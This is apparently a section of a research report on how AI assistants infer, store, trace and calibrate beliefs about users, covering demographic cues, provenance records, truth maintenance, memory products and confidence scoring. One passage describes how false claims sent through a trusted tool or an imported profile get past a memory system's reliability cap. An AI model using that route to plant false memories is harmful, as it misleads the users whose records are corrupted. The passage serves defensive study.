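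The researchers could correct the problem by steering the activations toward the identity the user had named. When the user had named none, steering toward "no information" worked badly, and stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. An assistant that has only guessed a user's gender needs this second kind of correction.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, traced the effect of such cues on film recommendations. They compared pairs of conversations that covered the same topics, but only one of which contained cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration. For each pair they computed

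*s* = ‖**a**(cued) − **a**(neutral)‖ / ‖**a**(request alone)‖,

where **a** is the list of activations at the end of the request for films, and the double bars measure a list's overall size. The larger *s* was, the more the recommendations usually differed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while those associated with white users changed none.

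Removing the direction of this difference from the activations often suppressed the cue's influence. This worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing one cue's influence while keeping another's worked only for some models and attributes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways, so results for hobbies may not hold for dialect.

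### Less tidy conversations

Ordinary users don't mention six stereotypical items in a row. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations by paid participants who had reported their own demographics. The study had Kimi K2.6, a large model, guess seven attributes from 7,481 of these conversations. The model did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on smaller Llama and Gemma models also performed poorly.

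The conversations still affected the advice that followed. When three models recommended a salary, the averages for different groups were at most $571 apart, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, while those about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Younger people talked more about job hunting, which may help explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

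It is unclear whether this involves a belief about the user. A model may infer that someone who asks about cheap hotels is less well off, or the mention of low prices may simply lead it to give a lower number next. The effect on the salary is the same either way, and a panel showing age, gender and education would not reveal it.

### What a probe shows about a belief's source

Probes can find information about the user in a model's activations, and steering can show that this information affects the answers, but neither establishes whether the user stated it or the model inferred it. A probe reading of "female, 90%" looks the same whether the user wrote "I'm a woman" or asked about clothing design. The percentage is the probe's confidence in its classification, which may differ from the model's confidence and from the probability that the belief is true.

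Some beliefs may have no source in the conversation. Holmov and colleagues averaged their user vectors over many conversations and read the user's attributes from the average. In all three models, this default user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though confidence was high only for good intentions. A model that addresses the baker as a man may be using this default rather than anything in the messages.

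Holmov and colleagues also found that probes don't transfer well from stated to inferred beliefs. They trained probes on requests that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored at least 0.98 on similar requests but only about 0.4 at predicting what the models inferred from natural conversations. Models may encode what a user says differently from what they infer. If so, a probe might be able to learn to tell the two apart. The low scores may also be due to the artificial format of the training requests, which each had a greeting and a cue followed by an unrelated task.

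Researchers can learn more about the source by comparing paired conversations. If the toaster warning appears in a chat with the baker's earlier requests but not in an otherwise identical chat without them, the requests led to the warning. This comparison also works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose activations outside researchers can't read.

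## How can a stored belief be kept linked to its evidence?

To check what the user said before it acts, a system needs a record. An *evidence link* is a pointer from a stored belief to the message, event or other belief that supports it. Database researchers have worked out what such links need to contain, and researchers in automated reasoning have shown how a program can use them to withdraw a conclusion. Those links were exact because the programs followed explicit rules. A language model follows no such rules when it summarises a conversation, which limits how much of this work applies to assistants.

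### What databases record about their answers

A database answers a query by combining rows from its tables. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses an invented travel portal to illustrate the records a database could keep of where an answer came from. One table lists travel agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query retrieves the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat trips. The answer includes BayTours, which has one row in the agency table and two boat trips in the tour table, to Santa Cruz and Monterey.

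*Where-provenance* identifies the cells the database copied a value from. BayTours' phone number comes from the phone column of its row in the agency table. *Why-provenance* identifies the sets of rows that are each enough to put BayTours in the answer. One set is the agency's row and the Santa Cruz trip, and another is the agency's row and the Monterey trip. BayTours therefore stays in the answer if it cancels one trip, which a plain list of all three rows wouldn't show.

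An assistant's belief that the user wants a gluten-free loaf for Saturday has where-provenance, because the words come from the user's message. The belief "coeliac disease" has only why-provenance, because the phrase appears in none of the user's messages and the assistant inferred it from their recipe requests. Missing where-provenance is therefore an easy-to-check warning that the model may have inferred something, but it isn't proof, since a fair paraphrase also uses new words. Matching words don't guarantee that a belief is right either, because they may describe someone other than the user.

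*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives another example of what a plain list leaves out. Two answers to its query, (*d*, *e*) and (*f*, *e*), have the same contributing rows, *r* and *s*. But (*d*, *e*) can be derived from *r* alone and (*f*, *e*) from *s* alone, so if *r* proves unreliable, the database should remove (*d*, *e*) but keep (*f*, *e*).

Their solution is to write the support for each answer as a polynomial, with a letter for every row. Multiplied letters stand for rows used together, and added terms stand for alternative derivations. The support for (*f*, *e*) is 2*s*² + *rs*, which stands for three derivations, two that use *s* twice and one that uses *r* and *s*. Setting *r* to zero leaves 2*s*², so the answer remains. The support for (*d*, *e*) is 2*r*² + *rs*, which becomes zero, so that answer is lost. A *semiring* is a number system with addition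 and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. These polynomials can be evaluated in any commutative semiring (one where the order of multiplication doesn't matter).

The same notation works for the baker. Suppose the assistant has stored the instruction "Don't suggest beer with dinner" for two reasons. It believes the user has coeliac disease, and most beer contains barley. The user also once wrote "I don't drink". Let *m* stand for the recipe requests, *a* for the assumption that the user eats what they bake, and *d* for the remark about drinking. The support for coeliac disease is *ma*, and the support for the instruction is *ma* + *d*. If the assumption fails, *a* becomes zero. The belief about the disease then has no support, but *d* still supports the instruction.

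A polynomial that records the support for a conclusion can be used to answer several questions, including how much confidence to place in it. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, uses the example of a zoologist who concludes that cats eat something grey. This can be derived in two ways, from cats eating mice (*p*) and mice being grey (*r*), or from cats eating rats (*q*) and rats being grey (*t*), so the polynomial is *pr* + *qt*. To get a confidence score, Tannen replaces each letter with a number and takes the larger of the two products instead of adding them. With 0.9 for *p* and *q*, 0.6 for *r* and 0.8 for *t*, the products are 0.54 and 0.72, so the conclusion scores 0.72. This score ignores the support from the weaker derivation, so it does not replace a proper calculation of the combined probability.

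Tannen also writes that it is "still not clear how to track negative information". That is a serious gap here, because the news that the bread was for somebody else is negative information. It leaves all the recipe requests in place and only removes a reason to read them as evidence of a disease. The polynomial handles this case only because it includes the unstated assumption *a*.

### How a program takes back a conclusion

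Handling exceptions of this kind was a main purpose of *truth maintenance systems*, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes Doyle's design and its successor. One part of the program draws conclusions, and another records the justification for each and works out what the program should currently believe.

In Doyle's system, a justification has two lists. It holds if the program believes everything on the first, the *inlist*, and nothing on the second, the *outlist*. For the belief that the user has coeliac disease, the inlist would contain the recipe requests and the outlist would contain "The recipes are for someone else". Once the user says the bread was for someone else, the program believes the entry on the outlist and the justification fails. If no other justification for the belief holds, the program marks the belief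 *out*.

"Out" means that the program doesn't hold the belief, and de Kleer stresses that this differs from believing the opposite. The baker's remark is no reason to store "User doesn't have coeliac disease". If the bread was for a sister with the disease, the user is more likely than average to have it, because coeliac disease runs in families.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose an assistant stores "User needs coeliac-safe snacks" because it believes the user has coeliac disease, and a later consolidation counts the snack entry as evidence for the disease. Each belief would then keep the other in the store even after the original evidence was gone. A truth maintenance system requires every chain of justifications to start from something outside the loop.

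De Kleer's own system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label for the beer instruction would contain two sets, one with the assumption that the user eats what they bake and one with the assumption that "I don't drink" was sincere. When a combination of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system adds that combination to a list of *nogoods* and stops using it. A belief holds if the system's current assumptions include all those in at least one of the sets in its label.

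Doyle's program can examine only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which de Kleer found awkward for problems with several possible explanations, such as diagnosing a faulty circuit. Labels let a program keep rival explanations side by side, for example that a baker has coeliac disease or that the baker has a gluten-free guest. This adds complexity, since *n* assumptions allow up to 2*ⁿ* combinations, and de Kleer says that the method doesn't suit every task.

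Research on language-model agents has returned to these ideas. *PACMI* (2026) cites Doyle's paper and proposes cascading invalidation of agents' memories. *MoM* (2026) keeps "state cells", which show what is currently true, on top of a provenance ledger.

### A record for the gluten-free loaf

An assistant also needs standard names for the links, especially if users are to move their records to another company's product. PROV, a vocabulary published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013, represents the entities, people and processes involved in producing a piece of data (Gil, Miles and colleagues, 2013, *PROV model primer*). An *entity* might be a message or a stored belief. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, in Dublin Core's summary, "bears responsibility" for an activity or an entity.

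Most of PROV consists of relations between these things, such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". The documentation for prov, a software library that implements the vocabulary, lists quotation and revision as special kinds of derivation, along with a relation for invalidation. An assistant could mark "Wants a gluten-free loaf" as quoted from one message and "Has coeliac disease" as derived from several messages. These relations describe a belief's history, so its source type and confidence need separate fields.

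A working record for the inferred belief might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | User has coeliac disease |
| Source type | Inferred |
| Evidence links | Messages 12, 31 and 58 (earlier recipe requests) and 74 (the loaf) |
| Original wording | "I need a gluten-free loaf to bake for Saturday" (message 74) |
| Speaker | The user, in all four messages |
| Time | Messages from 3 October to 19 November; belief written 19 November |
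| Confidence | 0.3 |
| Method | Conclusion by the model that writes memories, with its version and instructions |
| Assumption | The user eats what they bake |
| Status | Active |

Ordinary software can fill in the speaker, the times and the method, because it delivers the messages and calls the model. It can also compare the quotation with message 74, character by character. The model has to supply the claim, source type, choice of evidence, confidence and assumption, and it can get any of them wrong.

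Designers are more likely to leave out the assumption than any other field. Without it, the record contains only four genuine requests and a conclusion, and nothing in it changes when the user explains who the bread was for.

### Writing, merging, retrieval and retraction

On 19 November the software saves message 74 unchanged. The model then records three beliefs about the user: that they want a gluten-free loaf for Saturday (stated), that they have asked for gluten-free recipes (observed) and that they have coeliac disease (inferred). It derives two more records from the third belief, "Leave out oats" and "Don't suggest beer with dinner". Both should link to the record about the disease. If they linked directly to the recipe requests instead, they would remain after the belief about the disease was withdrawn.

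A week later, consolidation merges the record of recipe requests with a similar one, "Asked which cafés sell gluten-free cake". The merged record needs the evidence links from both. Zep (2026), the company behind the memory service of that name, warns that dropping either set leaves facts with no path back to their source. The wording "Has asked about gluten-free food" covers both records, but "Eats gluten-free" is a new conclusion, which the system should mark as inferred and store with its assumption. When a stated belief merges with an inferred one, the record should keep them as alternatives, so that the stated belief still has support if the inferred one is later removed.

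When the system retrieves a belief, it can give the model a short version of the record. If the user asks for a pasta recipe, "May have coeliac disease (inferred from recipe requests)" is enough, and the software can fetch the original messages if the user asks about them. Models sometimes ignore such labels, so the software may also need to filter what the model receives.

The right filter depends on which mistake is worse. Zep gives the example of a fact with three sources, only two of them verified. If the fact is an allergy, a doctor's assistant should act on it even when the only source is unverified, because missing an allergy is dangerous. If the fact is that a patient consented to a procedure, the assistant should act only when every source is verified. Zep lets the application choose the filter, much as Personis let applications choose a resolver.

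On 2 December the user writes, "The bread was for my sister, she's the one who can't have gluten." The software saves this as message 91. The model then has to detect that the message undermines the assumption that the user eats what they bake. This is the hardest step, because the message doesn't mention coeliac disease or directly contradict the record. Storing the assumption as a sentence helps, because a search for memories about who the food is for can then find it.

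The software then marks the assumption as withdrawn, links it to message 91 and follows the links to everything that depended on it. These steps require no further judgement from the model.

| Belief | Support | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Has asked for gluten-free recipes | Messages 12, 31, 58 and 74 | Survives |
| Wanted a gluten-free loaf for 21 November | Message 74 | Survives, as a fact about the past |
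| Has coeliac disease | The requests together with the assumption | Falls |
| Leave out oats | Coeliac disease | Falls |
| Don't suggest beer with dinner | Coeliac disease, or "I don't drink" (message 40) | Survives on message 40 |
| Has a sister who can't eat gluten | Message 91 | New |

The result depends on whether the record has a separate assumption for each request or one assumption shared by all of them. Strictly, the user has explained only one loaf, so with separate assumptions the belief about the disease would keep some support from messages 12, 31 and 58. With a shared assumption, the assistant would drop the belief at once. That fits the phrase "she's the one" better, but it would be too hasty if the user had said only "This one's for my sister". A cautious assistant could lower its confidence in the belief and ask whether the earlier recipes were also for the sister.

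The system should keep the withdrawn record, marked as withdrawn and linked to message 91. The four requests are still in the history, and a later consolidation that includes them without the correction could easily produce the same belief again.

### What current systems link, and what they lose

No product described here keeps the full record above, but several keep parts of it. Zep stores each message or document unchanged as an *episode*. For each fact, it lists the episodes that produced, repeated or contradicted it. When a new episode contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the fact and records when it stopped being true and which episode contradicted it. It stores the time a fact was true separately from the time the system received the information.

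These are the developer's own claims, but the design addresses a problem seen in Kwon's tests, where Zep stored a rumour of a promotion as fact and dropped the name of its source. An episode link would at least let someone recover the original message. The sister case is harder because Zep marks a fact as ended when something contradicts it, and the baker's remark doesn't strictly contradict the disease. The developer also describes links from facts to episodes but none between facts. If "Leave out oats" came from a later conversation, Zep would have no recorded path to it from the mistaken diagnosis.

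*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) presents Hindsight, a memory system from the company Vectorize that aims to separate evidence from inference. It has four networks, which store facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, the agent's opinions, and "observations". Hindsight's observations are summaries that a model writes from stored facts, so the term means nearly the opposite of "observed" in this report. Opinions have a confidence score between 0 and 1, but observations don't.

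Hindsight stores the agent's judgements, such as that Python is better for data science, as opinions. It stores objective facts, such as "Alice works at Google", in the world network. "User has coeliac disease" would probably go there too, without a confidence score, whether the user said it or the model guessed it. The separation also depends on how accurately a model sorts the facts into networks.

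Hindsight extracts only two to five facts from a conversation, each covering a whole exchange. In one sample, a single entry records that Bob suggested names for a playlist, Alice wanted something more unusual, and they settled on "Beach Beats". In the sourdough example, an entry like this could record both the assistant's suggestion and the user's "sounds good", so a reader could see whose idea it was.

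*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) comes closest to the record above. Every item *x* in its system has a provenance π(*x*) = ⟨*o*, *t*, *ev*⟩. The origin *o* is one of five types, including dialogue, documents and inference. The creation time *t* never changes, and the pointer *ev* leads back to raw material, possibly through intermediate summaries. The system adds new events to a timeline without replacing old ones.

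The system reads these items under a rule called the *citation lock*. An answer may cite only items that the model opened while working on it, and each claim must have support from at least one cited item. Otherwise, the system must decline to answer. Zhu and Wu say that this makes fabrication "structurally excluded".

That goes too far, because software can guarantee that the model opened what it cites, but deciding whether an item supports a claim takes judgement. The lock also doesn't prevent errors from false memories. An assistant can follow the rule by opening and citing the entry "User has coeliac disease" and still give the baker the wrong answer. Zhu and Wu add that the most trusted part of the memory can't drift from what the user wrote, because it is a fixed mapping from the user's own notes. But elsewhere they describe a language model extracting that part from conversations and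 files, in which case it could drift.

Their results don't settle the matter. Agent Zero Memory answered 95.60% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations. Mastra, which by their account keeps no provenance once it rewrites its log, scored 94.87%. The figures for rival systems came from different test set-ups, so the gap of 0.73 points means little. But Mastra's score does suggest that a system can do very well on such tests without being able to show where its beliefs came from.

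The table compares how the systems handle updates. The entries for Mem0, Memobase and Mastra, and part of the entry for Hindsight, rely on Zhu and Wu, whose company makes a competing product.

| System | What a belief links to | What an update does |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | All episodes that produced, repeated or ended it | Keeps the old fact with an end date |
| Hindsight | The source of each fact | Rewrites summaries; the newest version wins and earlier beliefs are lost |
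| Agent Zero Memory | Origin, time and raw material | Adds the new version beside the old |
| Mem0 | A source that disappears on update | Overwrites or deletes the old fact |
| Memobase | Nothing, since it deletes messages after processing them | Overwrites the old value |
| Mastra | Nothing, once it has rewritten its log | Deletes what the new version replaces |

### When a model writes the link

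A database query determines the provenance of its result, and software can compute that provenance exactly. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always give the same answers can still have different provenance, because they derive those answers differently. Nobody can read off how a language model turned a set of messages into a stored sentence. The model may have seen several sources, and Zep points out that the resulting fact can draw on any subset of them without matching the wording of any.

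Software can link each belief to everything the model read when it wrote the belief. These links are reliable, but if the model read forty messages, the baker has forty to check. The model can instead pick out the messages that mattered, which is far more useful to a reader, but its selection may be wrong. Software can detect a link to a message that doesn't exist, but it is much harder to detect a link to a real message that doesn't support the belief, or a list that omits the one message that counts against it. For example, the model might cite the four recipe requests as evidence of coeliac disease when it had actually relied on its own earlier phrase, "since you're coeliac".

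Links between versions of a belief have the same weakness. The memory product Supermemory uses a model to mark which memories update, extend or derive from others. Zhu and Wu object that these links have "no confidence, no audit trail, and no reported precision". If the model wrongly marks "Sister can't eat gluten" as an update to "User eats everything", the system may treat the second belief as out of date when it is still correct.

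Checking a belief against its links can also go wrong when the links are incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) presents DerivAudit, a test that checks whether the conversation history supports what a model writes to memory, including evidence the model didn't link. It counts both the unsupported memories a system keeps and the supported ones it discards. For example, a user might write "I got my diagnosis in May" in one conversation and "the coeliac thing is getting easier" in another. Together, the remarks support the belief that the user was diagnosed with coeliac disease in May, which neither establishes alone. If the model links only the remark about May, a checker that reads only that remark will discard a true belief.

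A system can reduce these problems by linking each belief to both the software's complete list of what the model read and the model's own selection from that list, with exact quotations. It should label the selection as the model's. A reader can then start with the quotations and check the full list if the quotations seem like weak evidence.

### Storage costs and deletion requests

Storing the text of these records takes little space. In Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users' data, users with saved memories had about 32 each. At roughly a hundred words per record, that is some 3,200 words per user. Keeping every possible derivation would take far more space, since Cheney and colleagues note that the number of sets of rows sufficient to produce a result can grow exponentially with the size of a database. Systems therefore store a smaller selection. Tannen reports an overhead of about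 30% for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that tracks provenance.

Model time is the larger overhead. Jin and colleagues, whose system stores evidence and factual claims as different types of memory, acknowledge that writing several types takes extra computation. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used more than 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, to take in a single long test conversation. They call the measurement independent, but it comes from the paper on Mem0, one of Zep's competitors. Zep's developers say they have since cut the cost of building its memory by 40% in six months, and that recording the links adds little to that cost compared with extracting the facts.

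Deletion is a harder problem, because recording provenance puts a user's words in more places. If a record copies the original wording, that copy remains after the user deletes the message, unless the system deletes the copy too. Storing only a pointer to the message avoids this, but the pointer no longer leads to any evidence once the message is deleted.

In Zep, deleting an episode removes a fact only if no other episode supports it. In its medical example, a patient's allergy appears in a health record, a laboratory report and a chat. Deleting the chat leaves the allergy in place but removes the patient's preference for being contacted by chat, which had no other source. Zep acknowledges two limits. The system doesn't rewrite summaries that other episodes still support, so a summary may still contain what the user deleted. And if a later episode marked a fact as no longer true, deleting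 that episode doesn't restore the fact.

For the baker, this second limit is an advantage. Suppose they delete the conversation about their sister because it concerns her health. In Doyle's system, this would remove the exception, so the old justification would hold again and the belief that the user has coeliac disease would return. In Zep, the belief would stay withdrawn, though the system would no longer have the reason for withdrawing it.

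A user who has corrected an assistant's false belief about their health may want no trace of it kept, but Agent Zero Memory and Zep keep superseded beliefs on purpose. If the system erases the withdrawn record, the false belief may come back when it next consolidates its memories. The system could instead keep a note that doesn't name the disease, such as "Don't infer the user's diet from recipe requests", but this would also stop it from drawing correct conclusions about what the user eats.

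## How confident should an assistant be in what it infers?

The working record for the gluten-free loaf gave "User has coeliac disease" a confidence of 0.3. A language model will produce a number whenever the software requires one, but the score is useful only if about 30% of beliefs scored 0.3 turn out to be true.

### Scoring confidence

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the beliefs that a calibrated assistant holds with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many beliefs together, so one case can't show whether 0.3 was the right confidence. Suppose an assistant held these five beliefs about the baker, and somebody later found out which were true.

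| Belief | Confidence *p* | True? | (*p* − *y*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Bristol | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Owns a stand mixer | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Has coeliac disease | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Bakes most weekends | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Has children | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, where *y* is 1 for a true belief and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

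The Brier score here is 0.27, and lower is better. This is worse than the 0.25 an assistant would get by assigning 50% to every belief. Most of the error comes from the belief about the disease, and holding that belief at 0.3 would have cut the score to 0.13. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns, so the score can also be used as a training reward.

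*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts beliefs into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share that were true:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

In the table, two of the three beliefs at 0.9 were true, a gap of 0.23 between confidence and accuracy. One of the two at 0.6 was true, a gap of 0.10. Weighting the gaps by the number of beliefs gives an ECE of 0.18. A real test needs far more beliefs, and the result depends on where the bins begin and end. An assistant could also get a perfect ECE by saying 60% about all five beliefs, since three of them are true, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell the true beliefs from the false ones. That strategy has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

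Both measures can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident in each of 200 beliefs. Users stated 100 of them, of which 95% are true, and the assistant inferred the other 100, of which 45% are true. Overall, 70% are true, so the assistant looks well calibrated even though it is too doubtful of what users said and too sure of its own guesses. Checking calibration separately for each source type would reveal this, but only if the store records the source type.

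### From a recipe request to a probability

Bayes' rule shows what confidence a single request for a gluten-free loaf would justify. Suppose that 1% of users have coeliac disease, that 40% of those users would send such a request, and that 2% of everyone else would. The two likelihoods are illustrative, and only their ratio, 20 to 1, affects the answer. If *C* is having the disease and *r* is the request, then

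P(*C* | *r*) = (0.40 × 0.01) / (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17.

Out of 10,000 users, 100 have coeliac disease, and 40 of them ask for the loaf. Among the other 9,900, 198 ask for it. So 40 of the 238 people who ask have the disease. The request is strong evidence, but the belief that a user who makes it has coeliac disease is probably false, because so few users have the disease.

Now suppose that consolidation turns the request into the summary "User bakes gluten-free", and the system later treats that summary as new evidence of the same strength, even though the baker has said nothing more. The odds of the disease began at 1 to 99. The message multiplied them by 20, and the summary multiplies them by 20 again, giving 400 to 99, or a probability of about 80%. Another summary counted the same way would raise the probability to nearly 99%.

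An assistant can also overcount requests that a user really did repeat. The baker's four requests aren't independent evidence that the baker has the disease, because someone who regularly cooks for a sister with the disease would also send all four. The later requests suggest a lasting need but are weak evidence of whose it is. A confidence of 30% is defensible on this evidence, but not the figure of over 99.9% that would come from multiplying the odds by 20 for each request.

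Software can prevent the first error if the summary has an evidence link to the original message. It can then detect that both items rest on message 74 and count that message only once. Without the link, the store contains two sentences that appear to support each other, and no formula can recover the right probability from them.

Trio, a 2006 database system from Stanford University, stored uncertain data together with its provenance, called *lineage*. It could hold alternative versions of an entry with a confidence for each, and it calculated the confidence of a result from its lineage, so an entry that contributed by two routes still counted once. Trio's lineage came from explicit queries, whereas an assistant that relies on a model to choose its evidence links may miss a shared source and count it twice.

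### Memories that update their own confidence

Some recent memory systems store probabilities for their beliefs about users and other subjects. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. An ordinary memory stores "API X failed", so the agent stops calling the service and never finds out that the problem was temporary. An assistant can make the same mistake with the baker. If it leaves wheat out of every recipe, it never sees the baker accept a wheat loaf, which would be evidence against the baker having the disease.

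Their system keeps rival conclusions side by side and shows the agent all of them. When new evidence supports a conclusion held at *p*, the system raises it to

*p*ₙₑw = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *Δ*), 0.99),

where *Δ* is a language model's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports it. This formula, called *noisy-OR*, treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion. Two pieces rated 0.7 give 0.91, and the formula doesn't check whether the second is a summary of the first. It also has no base rate. New conclusions enter memory at between 0.7 and 0.9, so "has coeliac disease" would start at 0.7 or higher, where Bayes' rule gave 0.17. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, whether it stood at 0.7 or 0.99.

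Liao and colleagues state that the stored values are "not calibrated probabilities", and they work better as a ranking. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the true conclusion had the highest value in 88% of cases once evidence had built up. With GPT-4o answering, the system scored 42.9, against 39.7 for Mem0. When the researchers planted false conclusions in a simulated household task, the system corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

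Bayes' rule does not always improve an assistant's memory. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for every possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. On part of the LoCoMo benchmark, replacing Bayes' rule with "keep the newest value" did not hurt performance. Nous had been treating every statement as equally reliable, so Bayes' rule could not give more weight to the more reliable ones.

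Singh then had a model estimate reliability from wording. Its estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. With these estimates, Nous found the current value every time in invented scenarios where facts changed and some statements were false. Keeping the newest value succeeded 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the original statements succeeded 90% of the time. However, confident statements were mostly true in these scenarios. In a separate group where the false statements sounded confident, Nous failed every time. The method also needs the speaker's hedges, which memory writers often remove.

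Confident wording is easy to fake. A false claim that began "Confirmed" received a reliability of 0.96, so Singh added a ceiling based on where the claim came from:

reliability = min(provenance, content).

With this cap, 50 false claims from a source rated 0.2 couldn't overturn a belief based on four trusted claims, but they did overturn it under all the simpler methods. For a user model, the cap could depend on source type. An inference recorded as "User has coeliac disease" would then get no more trust than an inference deserves, even though it is worded as a fact.

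The cap also blocks correct updates. When these came through a source rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The formula helps explain the drop because, with two possible values, it treats a report rated 0.5 as no evidence and a report rated 0.2 as evidence for the opposite value. A cap on the weight of weak sources would be easier to justify if the formula ignored low-rated reports instead.

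A false claim can also escape the cap by passing through a trusted source. When Singh sent the same false claims through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time. Importing a profile also sends claims through a trusted source, because the new assistant receives the old one's guesses in a message from the user. Passing the original low rating along with the claim stopped the attack in simulation, but Singh leaves the tracking this requires to future work.

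### Can models say how sure they are?

The simplest source for all these numbers is the model itself. Early results were encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces one method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who asked a model whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to the word "true". Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, written confidence estimates were better than estimates taken from the models' answer probabilities.

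The confidence that language models state in their answers is still too high on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The models were 88% confident on average but 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known in people. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

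Larger models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Strong models can therefore be well calibrated, and all of these models now have successors, but a developer can't assume good calibration from a model's accuracy or release date.

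Most such tests ask about trivia, science or logic. LifeEval, by Michael and colleagues, comes closer to testing beliefs about people. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to guess their age at death and say how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities come from US life tables. For the one-year range, models gave a confidence of 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, however, reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a true 54.2%, while other chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Reasoning models can evidently estimate group averages well when good statistics exist, but life tables don't cover inferences such as whether someone who asks for gluten-free bread has coeliac disease.

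Models also express more confidence in a claim when it seems to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same answers, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. An assistant reviewing its own memories might therefore be less overconfident if each entry were presented as a claim from someone else. This change improved calibration in their tests, though they didn't try it on beliefs about users.

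A model's internal estimate of its accuracy may be better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this internal estimate and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which lowered calibration error. Developers could also correct the stated numbers afterwards. If beliefs marked 0.9 are true 67% of the time, software can replace 0.9 with 0.67. This works when a model ranks its beliefs sensibly but states too much or too little confidence overall, as Sun and colleagues often found with self-audits. It also requires someone to find out which beliefs are true.

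### Asking the people concerned

In the email test of their General User Models, Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to judge propositions about themselves. Each person supplied 200 emails and judged ten propositions, chosen to cover different times and confidence levels. Participants accepted 76% of the propositions, including all those with top confidence.

The Brier score was 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 a system would get by saying 76% about every proposition, so the confidence ratings added very little by this measure. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 for always saying 79% and probably worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both studies and note that it mostly erred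 by being underconfident, which they prefer in a user model. Underconfidence is the safer mistake, but software that ignored beliefs below 50% would discard many true ones.

In the email study, the system was nearly as accurate without its search for related older propositions, at 73%, but its Brier score rose to 0.36. The search helped the system much more with judging how confident to be in its propositions than with generating them.

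How the system revises its scores is less reassuring. In one example, it assigned a confidence of 6 out of 10 both to the proposition that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing and to the proposition that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It then merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and gave that a 10. Even if the two observations were independent, noisy-OR would have given them only 8.4 out of 10, and the merged claim goes further than either of them.

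Participants' ratings can miss several kinds of error. Almost anyone would accept "values their privacy" or "is aware of the risks associated with investing", so vague propositions raise accuracy without showing that the system knows the person. Ratings also measure whether a proposition is true, not whether the evidence supports it, so a lucky guess counts as a success. And people may be poor judges of some claims about themselves, such as that they put their adviser before everyone else. They might reject an unflattering truth, or accept a claim because it seems plausible once they see it in writing.

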